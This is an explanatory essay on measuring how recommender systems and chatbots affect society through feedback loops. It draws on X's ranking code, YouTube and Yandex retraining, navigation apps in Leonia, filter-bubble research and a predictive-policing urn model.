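# Measuring how recommender and generative AI systems affect society, and telling feedback from other causes

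## How recommenders and chatbots learn from the people they influence

A recommender system (or recommender) is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a feed, videos on a homepage, songs in a stream or products in a shop. A generative system produces text, images or other content on request; the best-known kind is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies build both from records of what people clicked, wrote and preferred. What the software shows people partly shapes what they do next, and companies collect that new behaviour and use some of it to build the next version, which creates a feedback loop. Because the software and people's behaviour change together, anyone measuring the software's effect on society has to work out how much of the change comes from the loop and how much comes from people's existing tastes, the news, or other changes engineers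 made at the same time.

### Ranking, logging and retraining

The social network X has published much of its recommender's code, so outsiders can follow a single request through it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. When a user opens the "For You" page, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. For each candidate, a machine-learning model then predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement, meaning recorded activity such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's base score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

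score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. X keeps the current ones private (the public code lists 30, all with a placeholder value of zero), but documentation from 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Counting only likes and replies, with a like weighted at 1, a pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. A quarrelsome post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 1.62 = 1.67 and rank well above it. The code then applies further multipliers. With its default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its score. Filters drop anything older than 48 hours, and the software mixes in advertisements.

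Nothing in the sum directly measures whether a post was true or whether the reader was glad to see it. Companies try to estimate whether the reader was glad by using extra signals. The code X released in 2026 gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. YouTube records which videos a viewer watches, ignores or dismisses and how long they watch, and adds their answers to satisfaction surveys. YouTube says these signals total over 80 billion a day.

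Those logs become training data. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that fetches candidate videos for YouTube. Its engineers start with one of Google's Gemini language models and train it further on watch histories and video descriptions. They then train it to predict which video a user clicked, using a handcrafted reward to favour some clicks over others. The model continues to train every day on roughly 250 million examples, a mixture of recent and older data, while the older production model trains on several billion. Updating a model on newly collected data, including data the model itself influenced, is called retraining.

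Recommenders can learn from their users very quickly. The Sona Team's *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives a median delay of 45 minutes between a listening event and an updated model in production at the streaming service Yandex Music.

A recommender can also adapt to a viewer without being retrained. The input to YouTube's model includes the viewer's recent watches, around a hundred of them in one of the set-ups that He and colleagues tested. A new watch can therefore change that viewer's next page without changing the model. When the same watch enters the training data, it also slightly changes the model for everyone. An experiment that measures the effect of feedback by switching off retraining would remove only this second effect, so it could miss the feedback that comes through the viewer's recent watches.

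### How a chatbot learns

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" are all likely next words. The text comes from the public web, partners, users and paid human trainers.

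A model that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a second stage called post-training. Typically, people write example answers or pick the better of two answers, and developers turn those preferences into a reward and use reinforcement learning to train the model to increase it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about its model Claude Opus 5, lists both prompts and preference data of this kind.

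Chatbot makers can also train on users' conversations. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user allows it or sends feedback through a thumbs button. According to *What if I want to keep my history on*, OpenAI's setting that allows training is on by default for personal accounts, both free and paid, and off by default for business customers. Chatbot makers therefore learn from what people publish, how they rate responses and what they type in conversations.

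### Three variables and three links

People worried about recommenders have usually talked about filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argued that researchers had defined these terms in so many ways that nobody could compare the results. They proposed studying a loop between three variables instead: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they believe, prefer and feel.

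Engagement, what the system shows, and what people think form a causal loop. A recommender that optimises for engagement shows more of whatever people engaged with before. What it shows affects what people think, a link long studied as media effects. What people think then affects what they engage with, because they tend to prefer material that fits their views. Psychologists and communication researchers call this tendency selective exposure.

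Designers directly control only the link from engagement to what is shown. An engineer can change a weight one day and see different pages the next. The other two links depend on human psychology and everything else in people's lives, so designers can influence them only indirectly. Even the link designers control changes over time, because creators notice which videos now get attention and make more of them, which changes the pool the recommender selects from.

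YouTube tells creators that its algorithm follows the audience. This is a fair description of the designer's link, but it leaves out the possibility that the algorithm has also influenced what the audience chooses to watch. That possibility is the reason for calling the process a loop.

Stray and colleagues thought in 2023 that each of the links probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small, inconsistent and dependent on context. They did not think anyone had shown the complete feedback loop. One study might measure the political slant of recommended videos, another the emotions in people's posts, and a third how many days a week people read a certain newspaper, and such results can't be combined to show the whole loop.

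They also warned against inferring what people think from what they click on. Strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with material from the other side. In one study they cite, people who had visited white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to look at the *New York Times* site in a given month. Presumably few of those visitors agreed with the paper's editorial views. A study of the feedback loop therefore needs a measure of people's opinions that doesn't come from what they view, which in practice mostly means asking them.

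### Two evenings on a video site

Suppose we want to measure the three variables for an imaginary viewer, Marta, and videos predicting that the financial system is about to collapse. We can measure what she is shown by counting these videos among the twenty on her homepage, and what she engages with by recording whether she watches at least two minutes of one. We can measure what she thinks by asking her in a survey how likely a crash is within the year, on a scale from 0 to 100.

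On the first evening the homepage holds two collapse videos, and Marta would answer 20. One has a good title, and she watches eleven minutes of it. She also watches a cooking video and ignores the other eighteen. The site logs all of this, including the ignored videos. Her watch history now contains a collapse video, and viewers with similar histories have tended to click on more of them, so the predicted probabilities for that topic go up. Within a day or so the model is also retrained on millions of examples, including her activity from that evening, which slightly changes the pages shown to a few strangers who resemble her.

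The second evening's homepage has five collapse videos, and she watches three of them. By the end she would answer 30. She searches for the price of gold and subscribes to a channel about it, which she would not have done the day before. These new signals come partly from her change of mind, and the third evening's page will reflect them.

The company's logs would show that Marta went from watching one video about financial collapse to watching three, but this wouldn't mean her interest had tripled. With five such videos on the page instead of two, she would have watched more of them even if her interest hadn't changed. A bank may also have failed that afternoon, in which case she might have looked for news about financial collapse on any site or in a newspaper.

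Her answers also wouldn't keep climbing by ten points an evening. Recommenders often include a step that keeps a page varied, a person's time is limited, and friends and family influence her too. Stray and colleagues expect a loop to reach some kind of saturation, but they treat how far people move before then, and how many rounds it takes, as open questions for measurement. Whether the rounds produce much change overall depends on the combined strength of all three links.

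### Why a chatbot's loop is different

The same variables can describe a chatbot. The content shown is the chatbot's answer. The content people engage with is harder to define, and might include the questions they ask, the answers they accept or rate, and the sentences they paste into an email or a web page.

The chatbot's feedback loop is slower. A chatbot can adapt its replies immediately to what the user typed earlier in the same conversation, but the conversation changes the underlying model only if the developer trains on it and releases the result. Anthropic says the web crawling for Claude Opus 5, which it released on 23 July 2026, ran from March 2024 to July 2026. Some of that text was therefore more than two years old at release, compared with Yandex's 45 minutes.

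Everyone who uses a given version of a chatbot also gets largely the same model. Recommenders share their models between users too, but they combine them with long personal histories, so Marta's homepage and her neighbour's can become more different over time. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, so they have a personal loop of this kind as well. In the shared model, however, the preferences of the raters and of users whose chats went into training change the answers everyone gets. A user who opts out of training stops contributing to these changes but still gets the changed answers. A change caused by the loop could also reach all users at the same time, leaving no unaffected group to compare them with.

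The third difference is that a chatbot's output is text, which developers can use as training data. Recommenders have no close counterpart to this, because they order videos but do not make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately train on synthetic data, meaning material that AI models generated. Developers may also collect chatbot text from users' chats, which include the model's replies, and from web pages where people have published it. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much text comes from each source. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, a university lab's assessment of Anthropic's disclosure, notes that the company does not list the services that supplied user data or the models that generated the synthetic text.

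The three-variable scheme does not fit well when a model's text ends up in training data, because this feedback loop can form without anyone changing their mind. For example, a chatbot often uses certain phrases, a shop owner pastes them into a product page, perhaps without reading them, and a later model trains on the page.

### Coevolution, and influence that runs one way

Such cases fall under the broader concept of human-AI coevolution, which Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) define in *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. In the full paper, first circulated as *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), they describe a cycle in which users' choices produce the data that train the recommender, which then influences their next choices. Librarians and television advertisements also influenced choices, but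 in their view AI has magnified the reach, persuasiveness, speed and complexity of the process, and the trail of data it leaves.

Their definition does not require a change of belief. One of their examples is Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where in 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and onto narrow local streets that residents could not get out of their driveways. The drivers' new routes changed travel times, which the apps then used for the next round of directions, and none of this depended on what the drivers believed about Leonia. Stray and colleagues require a change in what people think, so they would exclude this case. Their narrower model seems the better guide for questions about political hostility or mental health, but it would miss most of what happens in congestion or the concentration of sales on a few products.

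The two groups also disagree less than they seem to about how long a loop lasts. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a potentially endless cycle, while Stray and colleagues describe saturation. Both can be right, since a company may keep retraining its model forever while each round changes people less than the one before.

A feedback loop needs influence in both directions, but much of the evidence offered for such loops shows influence in only one. The study material that an extremist organisation gives its recruits may change them profoundly, even though the recruits don't change the material. Stray and colleagues use this case to show that a person can go down a rabbit hole without feedback. In other cases, only the person influences the system. A music service may spend a month learning that a listener likes Portuguese guitar and fill the stream with it, while the listener's taste stays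 the same. The stream gets narrower and the listener plays more guitar music, so the logs could look very much as if the service had changed the listener's taste.

Pedreschi and colleagues complained that existing data typically record users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and that outsiders had no information on how often platforms retrain their models. Yandex's figure for retraining frequency is a welcome exception.

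### Some vocabulary for separating causes

The claim that the loop changed Marta depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to her under an alternative that researchers must specify. "No recommender", "the same recommender without retraining" and "a page sorted by date" are different alternatives and could give different answers. Nobody can observe the same Marta both ways, so researchers have to find other people whose outcomes can stand in for hers under the alternative.

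In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which system, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Companies constantly run these experiments, which they call A/B tests. Yandex tested its new recommender against the old one on smart speakers and found 4.53% more active users with the new model, according to the *Sona Technical Report*. That is good evidence that the new model caused more people to listen, but we can't tell from this figure whether the model changed anyone's taste or whether feedback contributed to the gain.

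An observational study compares people or periods without randomly assigning them to groups. It is always at risk of confounding, where some other factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The bank failure, for example, might have affected both Marta's viewing and her fear of a crash. Feedback loops add the risk of algorithmic confounding, which is the error of treating behaviour shaped by past recommendations as the user's independent preference. Randomisation deals with ordinary confounding but has a weakness in social settings. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that recommendations still affect the control group indirectly, through the choices of people in the treatment group.

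Two statistical terms appear in nearly every result. The standard deviation (s.d.) measures how widely values spread around their average, and it lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales. If answers to Marta's survey question have an s.d. of 25 points, an average rise of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 s.d. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval from 1 to 9 points would be evidence against a rise of zero, but the rise could still be trivial or fairly large.

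## What counts as an effect on society

An effect on society is a difference that a system makes to a whole population, compared with a stated alternative. Some of these differences are sums of individual changes. If a video site gets each of a million people to watch ten more minutes a day, the population watches ten million more minutes a day. Others depend on how people's outcomes relate to each other, so adding up the individual changes doesn't measure them. Suppose two people rate their trust in the police at 40 and 60 out of 100, and after a year on the site they answer 20 and 80. The two changes add up to zero, but the gap between their ratings has tripled.

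A societal effect can consist entirely of facts about individuals, but measuring it requires looking at those facts together. Examples include the gap between two people's answers, inequality, the concentration of sales on a few products, and the range of books that a town reads.

### Four levels of outcome

Pappalardo and colleagues sorted the outcomes in 144 articles into four levels. Individual outcomes are effects on users, such as how many different songs a listener plays. Item outcomes are effects on the things recommended, such as how many people buy a certain book. Model outcomes are changes in the software itself, such as changes in how varied a chatbot's wording is after each round of training on text that chatbots wrote. Systemic outcomes are collective, such as the share of all sales that goes to the ten most popular titles.

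Whether variety rises or falls can depend on whether it is measured for each person or for the whole group. Suppose three people use a library's website, and one reads a history book, one a thriller and one a cookbook. Each person reads one title, and the group reads three different titles. The library then adds a recommender, which leads all three to read the same history book and the same thriller. Each person now reads two titles, so individual variety has doubled, but the group also reads only two different titles, so collective variety has fallen by a third.

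The cookbook has gone from one reader to none, which is an item outcome. If the library retrains the recommender on the new loans alone, the data will contain no evidence that anybody likes the cookbook, so the model will probably stop recommending it, which is a model outcome. The question of whether the recommender made reading more varied therefore has no single answer. Lower collective variety isn't obviously bad either, since any two of the readers can now talk about both books.

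Researchers have found results of this kind at real companies. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Lee and Hosanagar on film sales at a large North American retailer. "Who bought this also bought that" recommendations led individual customers to buy a wider variety of films but made total sales less varied. Holtz and colleagues found the reverse among about 900,000 Spotify premium users. Podcast recommendations based on a person's listening history made each person's listening less varied and the whole group's more varied.

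The choice of comparison may explain part of this contradiction. The retailer's control group got no recommendations, while Spotify's got the most popular podcasts. That would push everyone towards the same few shows, so almost any personalised recommendations would look varied across users by comparison.

### Good advice and a blocked driveway

An unread cookbook does little harm, but the drivers whom navigation apps sent through Leonia, New Jersey, did more, even though each was following sensible advice. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that drivers had used the town to avoid queues for the George Washington Bridge for decades before the apps. In Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018), the mayor said that about 4,000 cars used to enter Leonia during rush hours, rising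 to 12,000 when there was a hold-up at the bridge. One resident said it sometimes took her 10 or 15 minutes to back out of her driveway.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 drivers want to reach a bridge. The highway takes 30 minutes however many cars are on it. The side streets take 10 minutes when empty, plus 2 minutes for every 100 cars. An app that always gives the quickest route will keep sending drivers into the side streets until those take 30 minutes too:

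10 + 2 × (cars ÷ 100) = 30

This happens only when all 1,000 cars are there. Every driver got correct advice, but nobody arrives sooner than if they had all stayed on the highway. The 700th driver to turn off, for instance, saves 6 minutes but delays the 699 already on the side streets by about 14 minutes in total. If only 500 drivers had turned off, the side streets would have taken 20 minutes, and the average journey for all 1,000 would have been 25. The traffic also affects people who live on the side streets, who may never have opened the app.

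Simulations of real cities don't always turn out this badly. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated Florence, Milan and Rome while raising the share of drivers who follow an app from none to all. In heavy traffic, emissions fell when a few drivers used an app, but the benefit often shrank as more joined and their routes converged on fewer roads. In Rome, heavy use of Bing Maps left emissions as much as 9.1% higher than with no app. In Milan, Google Maps still cut emissions by about a fifth when everybody used it. TomTom's "eco" routes, which take account of each car's fuel consumption, showed similar trends, so choosing routes to save fuel for each car did not guarantee lower emissions across the city.

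Leonia's response also raised the problem of whom to count. In January 2018 the town closed 60 side streets to most non-residents at rush hour, with a possible fine of $200. Traffic moved back to the main roads. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued the town and complained that the ban was pushing cars into neighbouring towns. CBS News' *Judge Rules Against Leonia, N.J.'s Controversial Street Signs* reported that a judge ordered the town to take the signs down because the state had not approved the ban and the ban had clogged state roads.

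The ban probably looks like a success if we count only Leonia's residents, but it may not if we also count commuters and the neighbouring towns. Measuring any systemic outcome requires deciding whom to count, and a company or a town can make its results look better by leaving out the people who are made worse off.

### Moving between levels

Researchers often measure effects at one level and draw conclusions about another. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, found that drivers following the app's directions saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. This doesn't imply that the whole city would save 6.5% of its travel time if everyone used the app. In the invented bridge example, the first driver to turn off saves nearly 20 minutes, but if a thousand drivers turn off, they save no time.

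*Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* uses the term "atomistic fallacy" for inferring a relationship between groups from one between individuals. Stray and colleagues criticize a similar inference in research on recommenders, from what individuals read to how well a democracy works. Suppose an experiment showed that a new feed made people read less political news. To say anything about elections, we would also need to know which people read less, whether they vote, and how parties and newspapers reacted.

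The ecological fallacy is the reverse error, inferring facts about individuals from data about groups. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts the classic case, in which the sociologist W. S. Robinson found that US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. Both can be true if immigrants tended to settle in states where most other people could already read. Similarly, Stray and colleagues point out that a region with more internet use might also have more political hostility, but the heavy internet users could be students and the hostile people their grandparents.

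Some researchers have overcorrected by assuming that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth than associations between groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises this belief, which is common in epidemiology. When the question is about a population, it is often right to measure the population, as in Leonia, where studying drivers one at a time could not have revealed the problem.

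### Three different filter bubbles

Many of the outcomes that worry people most, such as polarization and filter bubbles, are harder to measure than counts of cars or book titles because nobody can observe them directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such abstractions constructs. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers capture it. Validity is always a matter of degree, and researchers argue for it by showing, for example, that the numbers look plausible, cover the whole idea, agree with other good measures of it and don't mainly track something else.

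Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the danger with software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted who would cost the most. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected. Software like this could predict costs perfectly and still be a bad measure of need.

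Researchers don't agree on what a "filter bubble" is. Stray and colleagues collected five conflicting definitions. Eli Pariser, who popularised the term in 2011, wrote of "a unique universe of information for each of us". Axel Bruns defined it in 2019 as a group whose members prefer to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders. Leysen and colleagues (2022) defined it as a fall in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time.

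These definitions classify the same people differently. Two people whose feeds stay highly varied but have nothing in common are each in a bubble by Pariser's phrase, but not by the definition from Leysen and colleagues. A closed circle of friends who write each other letters could be a bubble by Bruns's definition, even though no algorithm is involved.

The measurements differ just as much, and their results can't be converted into one another. In Stray and colleagues' examples, one team calculated how far people's opinions were from those of their contacts in a simulated network. Another measured the share of a person's news visits over four weeks that went to sites with the opposite political slant. A third averaged the slant of the videos that YouTube recommended.

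Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) coded 40 empirical studies for *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* and found that the term covered three phenomena. Some researchers look for narrowing in what the system shows, some in what users do, and some in what users prefer or believe. Marta, the imaginary viewer of videos about financial collapse, would show signs of all three, because the system showed her more of these videos, she watched more of them, and she came to think a crash more likely. A viewer who got the same homepage but ignored the extra videos would show only the first. Researchers could correctly report a filter bubble if they studied that viewer's homepage, and none if they studied the viewer's opinions.

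The related idea of an echo chamber has the same problem. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. These counts don't settle whether echo chambers exist, because the studies measured different things. Studies of who interacts with whom on a platform usually found clusters of like-minded people. Surveys of everything people read and watch, including newspapers and television, usually didn't find people cut off from other views. Someone who reposts only political allies but also watches the evening news would appear to be in an echo chamber in the first kind of study but not in the second.

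The choice of method affects which people seem to be at risk. In several of the platform studies, more active users were more enclosed. In surveys by Dubois and colleagues, people who were more interested in politics and used more varied media were less likely to be in an echo chamber. These findings may not conflict, because the studies use different meanings of "active" and "enclosed".

Polarization is no better defined. Pappalardo and colleagues count at least twelve definitions in use. Researchers can address this by reporting what they measured, such as the share of a homepage devoted to one topic, and arguing separately that it is a good measure of something people care about.

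### Readings of the public good

Better measurement can't settle every disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about the idea itself. The second kind are disputes about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about them openly, because hiding them in mathematics shuts out those the system affects. Most disputes about "the public good" are of the second kind.

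Suppose Marta's video site must choose whether to put two or five collapse videos on her homepage. If the public good means satisfying people's preferences, the company could show Marta both versions and let her choose, or ask her the next day whether she was glad she had watched the videos. Her clicks alone would be a poor guide to her preferences. If the public good means well-being, researchers would track her sleep, anxiety and satisfaction with life over some months, and the version she prefers might do worse on those measures.

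These two readings can conflict. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what a recommender should do when a user wants dieting videos and the system can infer that the user has an eating disorder. If research indicates that the videos make eating disorders worse, withholding them could count as a success on a well-being metric but would count as a failure on a metric of satisfied preferences.

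A third reading starts from people's stated values, which the same paper defines as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". If Marta says she wants to understand the economy, the test is whether her beliefs about it become more accurate, even if the accurate videos bore her. She might also say that she wants control over what she sees. The paper notes that placebo controls, which change nothing, can make users more satisfied, so a fake switch could raise scores on a satisfaction survey. Measuring whether Marta got the control she wanted would require checking that the switch worked.

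All three readings are weak because they can be applied one person at a time. Pedreschi and colleagues object that most research on recommenders aims at individual benefit and company profit and neglects common goods. For example, a survey of satisfied drivers would have missed the effect on the residents of Leonia.

On a fourth reading, the public good is whatever a fair democratic procedure decides. A legislature or a citizens' panel might rule, for example, that a fifth of every news feed must be local. Researchers would measure whether companies complied. They would also assess whether the procedure was fair, based on who took part, what they knew and whether the people affected had a say. This reading also requires defining which public gets to decide. The commuters Leonia's council kept out had no vote there, but the state, which answers to a larger public, took their side.

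Researchers don't have to choose between these readings before they start measuring. The number of cars on a street, the time it takes to leave a driveway and the number of titles a town reads are the same under every reading. They can also report gains and losses separately for each group, so that people with different values can weigh them for themselves.

In the bridge example with 500 cars on the side streets, the drivers save 10 minutes each, or 5,000 minutes in total. Suppose 200 residents each lose 10 minutes getting out of their driveways, or 2,000 minutes in total. Someone who counts everyone's minutes equally would keep the streets open, while someone who thinks a resident's minute is worth more than 2.5 times a driver's would close them. Researchers can calculate the 2.5 from traffic data, but they can't use that data to determine whether the residents deserve that much weight.

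Sometimes the conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight each group's time gets. When all 1,000 cars take the side streets, the drivers save no time and the residents still lose some, so anyone who gives the residents' time any weight would judge the result worse. Even then, somebody must have measured how long residents wait to leave their driveways, because the app's own records would cover the drivers' journeys but not these waits.

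## The argument that feedback loops must be measured to serve the public good

Pedreschi and colleagues end their account of human-AI coevolution with a claim about policy. Pedreschi and colleagues write that "only by accurately measuring" and understanding how recommenders influence people can researchers help policymakers make sensible decisions. They want governments to encourage platforms to evaluate feedback loops in the way that other industries already evaluate pollution and the side effects of drugs. Spelled out, the case for measurement has six premises:

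1. Companies build their systems to optimise proxies, such as engagement, which stand in for things that are harder to measure.
2. A proxy can diverge from the public good.
3. A feedback loop can enlarge the divergence.
4. The data the system collects may not reveal the divergence.
5. Tests before release cannot predict it.
6. Measurement from outside the loop can reveal it and change what companies and governments do.

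The conclusion is that anyone who wants a loop to serve the public good has to measure it.

Five of the premises are empirical, so evidence could show that they are false for a particular system. The claim that proxies diverge from the public good is only partly empirical, because it also depends on how one defines "the public good". The claim that a loop can enlarge a divergence is partly mathematical, since one can use a model to prove that this is possible, but showing that it happens requires data.

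Hardly anyone disputes that companies optimise proxies. X's published code, for example, adds up predicted likes and replies. YouTube's satisfaction surveys may be a better proxy than clicks, but they still measure only what viewers report, not whether their time was well spent. Companies also cannot easily stop using proxies. As Stray and colleagues point out, most AI technologies work by optimising some metric, so a company that stops optimising for engagement has to choose something else to optimise.

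### Do clicks reveal what people want?

Revealed preferences are the preferences economists infer from people's behaviour. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches cooking contests every night arguably wants cooking contests. On this view, engagement is a good guide to what people want, and critics of engagement ranking are just objecting to other people's tastes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they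 wanted to see tweets like it.

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so at least for politics, the ranking held their attention with tweets they said they would rather not see.

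The tweets the algorithm selected were also more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24 s.d.) and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17 s.d.). The political tweets it selected expressed more anger (by 0.75 s.d.). Because the same people received both sets of tweets, the difference can't be due to some users having angrier tastes than others.

A company can't use clicks to find out whether clicks are a good measure of what people value, so it needs another measure. The survey that Milli and colleagues used gave different results from engagement on politics. Some of that gap may exist because people give respectable answers in surveys and then do what they really want, and the small overall preference for the algorithm's tweets suggests that clicks do carry real information about what people value. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a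 whole, and the comparison covers a single moment.

Even if clicks perfectly revealed what each person wanted, engagement might not serve the public good. Drivers in Leonia wanted the fastest route, but their traffic kept residents from getting out of their driveways.

Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preference and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. They were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards the other side. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents.

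### Two districts and an urn

Some police departments use software that forecasts where crime will happen and send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they see, and the department feeds those records back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls. Its standard for success was that each district's share of the police should match its share of the crime.

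Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime and share one officer. An urn starts with one red ball for A and one black ball for B. Each day the police department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime, which is equally likely in either district, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

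The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A with probability 2/3. The next recorded crime is therefore in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two recorded crimes are both in A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one crime in each.

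After two recorded crimes, then, the urn is twice as likely to hold three balls of one colour and one of the other as it is to hold two of each. After 98, it holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less and the share of patrols going to A settles down. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about where it settles. If the urn starts with *r* red balls and *b* black ones, the long-run share *x* is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

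*x*^(*r* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1)

With one ball of each colour, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that one of the two identical districts ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. The chance that A's share ends up between 45% and 55% is only 10%.

Small real differences between areas make the problem worse. If an officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime on a visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them.

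The department would have trouble noticing any of this. If A's share settles at 80%, the software forecasts that 80% of recorded crimes will be in A, and about 80% of them are. The forecasts look accurate, and more data only makes the department more confident in them. Nobody could learn from the crime records alone that the two districts are the same.

A good objection is that the department could discover the problem from a patrol log, because dividing crimes by visits would give the same rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues' repair works similarly. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the department discards 90% of the crimes recorded there and 10% of those recorded in B. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate for A and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate for B, so neither district has an advantage.

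The premise about hidden divergence therefore depends on which data the company or department keeps. A video site that logs both what it showed Marta and what she watched can correct for having shown her five collapse videos instead of two. A police department can make a similar correction by dividing recorded crimes by visits, but only if officers notice crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people in A because they expect trouble there, dividing by visits won't help, and the department needs information from outside the loop, such as a survey of victims. The video site's logs have a similar limit, since they don't record Marta's opinion about a crash.

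In the model, reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. When the two districts have equal crime and residents report it at its true rate, giving their reports any weight eventually brings the patrols back to an even split. When crime differs between the districts, the reports reduce the error but don't remove it.

The urn model proves that a loop can create a large gap out of nothing, but it is far simpler than real software. Ensign and colleagues therefore also used data on drug crime in Oakland to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that police used in Los Angeles and other cities. They took the true crime rates from estimates of drug use, which don't depend on where police patrol. By those rates, the first of the two districts with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between them. Over 300 simulated years,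 PredPol's allocations varied wildly from one run to the next and did not converge on that figure. When PredPol used the filtered records, its allocations stayed around 56.7%, though they were still very noisy.

Chatbots could create a similar loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a personalised assistant that infers and serves a user's present values could keep people holding views they would otherwise have outgrown, and so slow moral change in society. The prediction is reasonable given how such assistants work, but the effect has not yet been measured.

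### Are the effects too small to matter?

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find effects that are small, conflicting or indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers usually give the trials more weight, and many conclude that the worries are overblown. If those reviewers are right, a loop may enlarge the divergence without making it large enough to matter.

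A small average effect can matter in a large population. If anxiety scores among 100 million users followed a bell curve and a system raised every score by 0.1 standard deviations, nobody would notice the change in a friend. But the share of users more than 2 standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 600,000 more people with very high anxiety.

An average effect can also be zero when the individual effects are large. If a hundred cities each ran the equal-crime urn, one district or the other would get more than three quarters of the patrols in about half of them. But district A's average share across all the cities would be close to 50%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would report no effect.

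These replies show only that small effects might matter, not that they do. The size of an effect is an empirical question, so anyone who says the effects are small is already relying on measurements. If good studies of a system were able to detect the larger possible effects but kept finding almost no effect, the case for expensive monitoring of that system would weaken.

### What tests before release can miss

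*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a model that behaves well by some agreed standard can have unforeseen effects, because its actions change its environment and the data that later versions learn from. When the model is tested, people have not yet adapted to it. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's warning that evaluations often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world.

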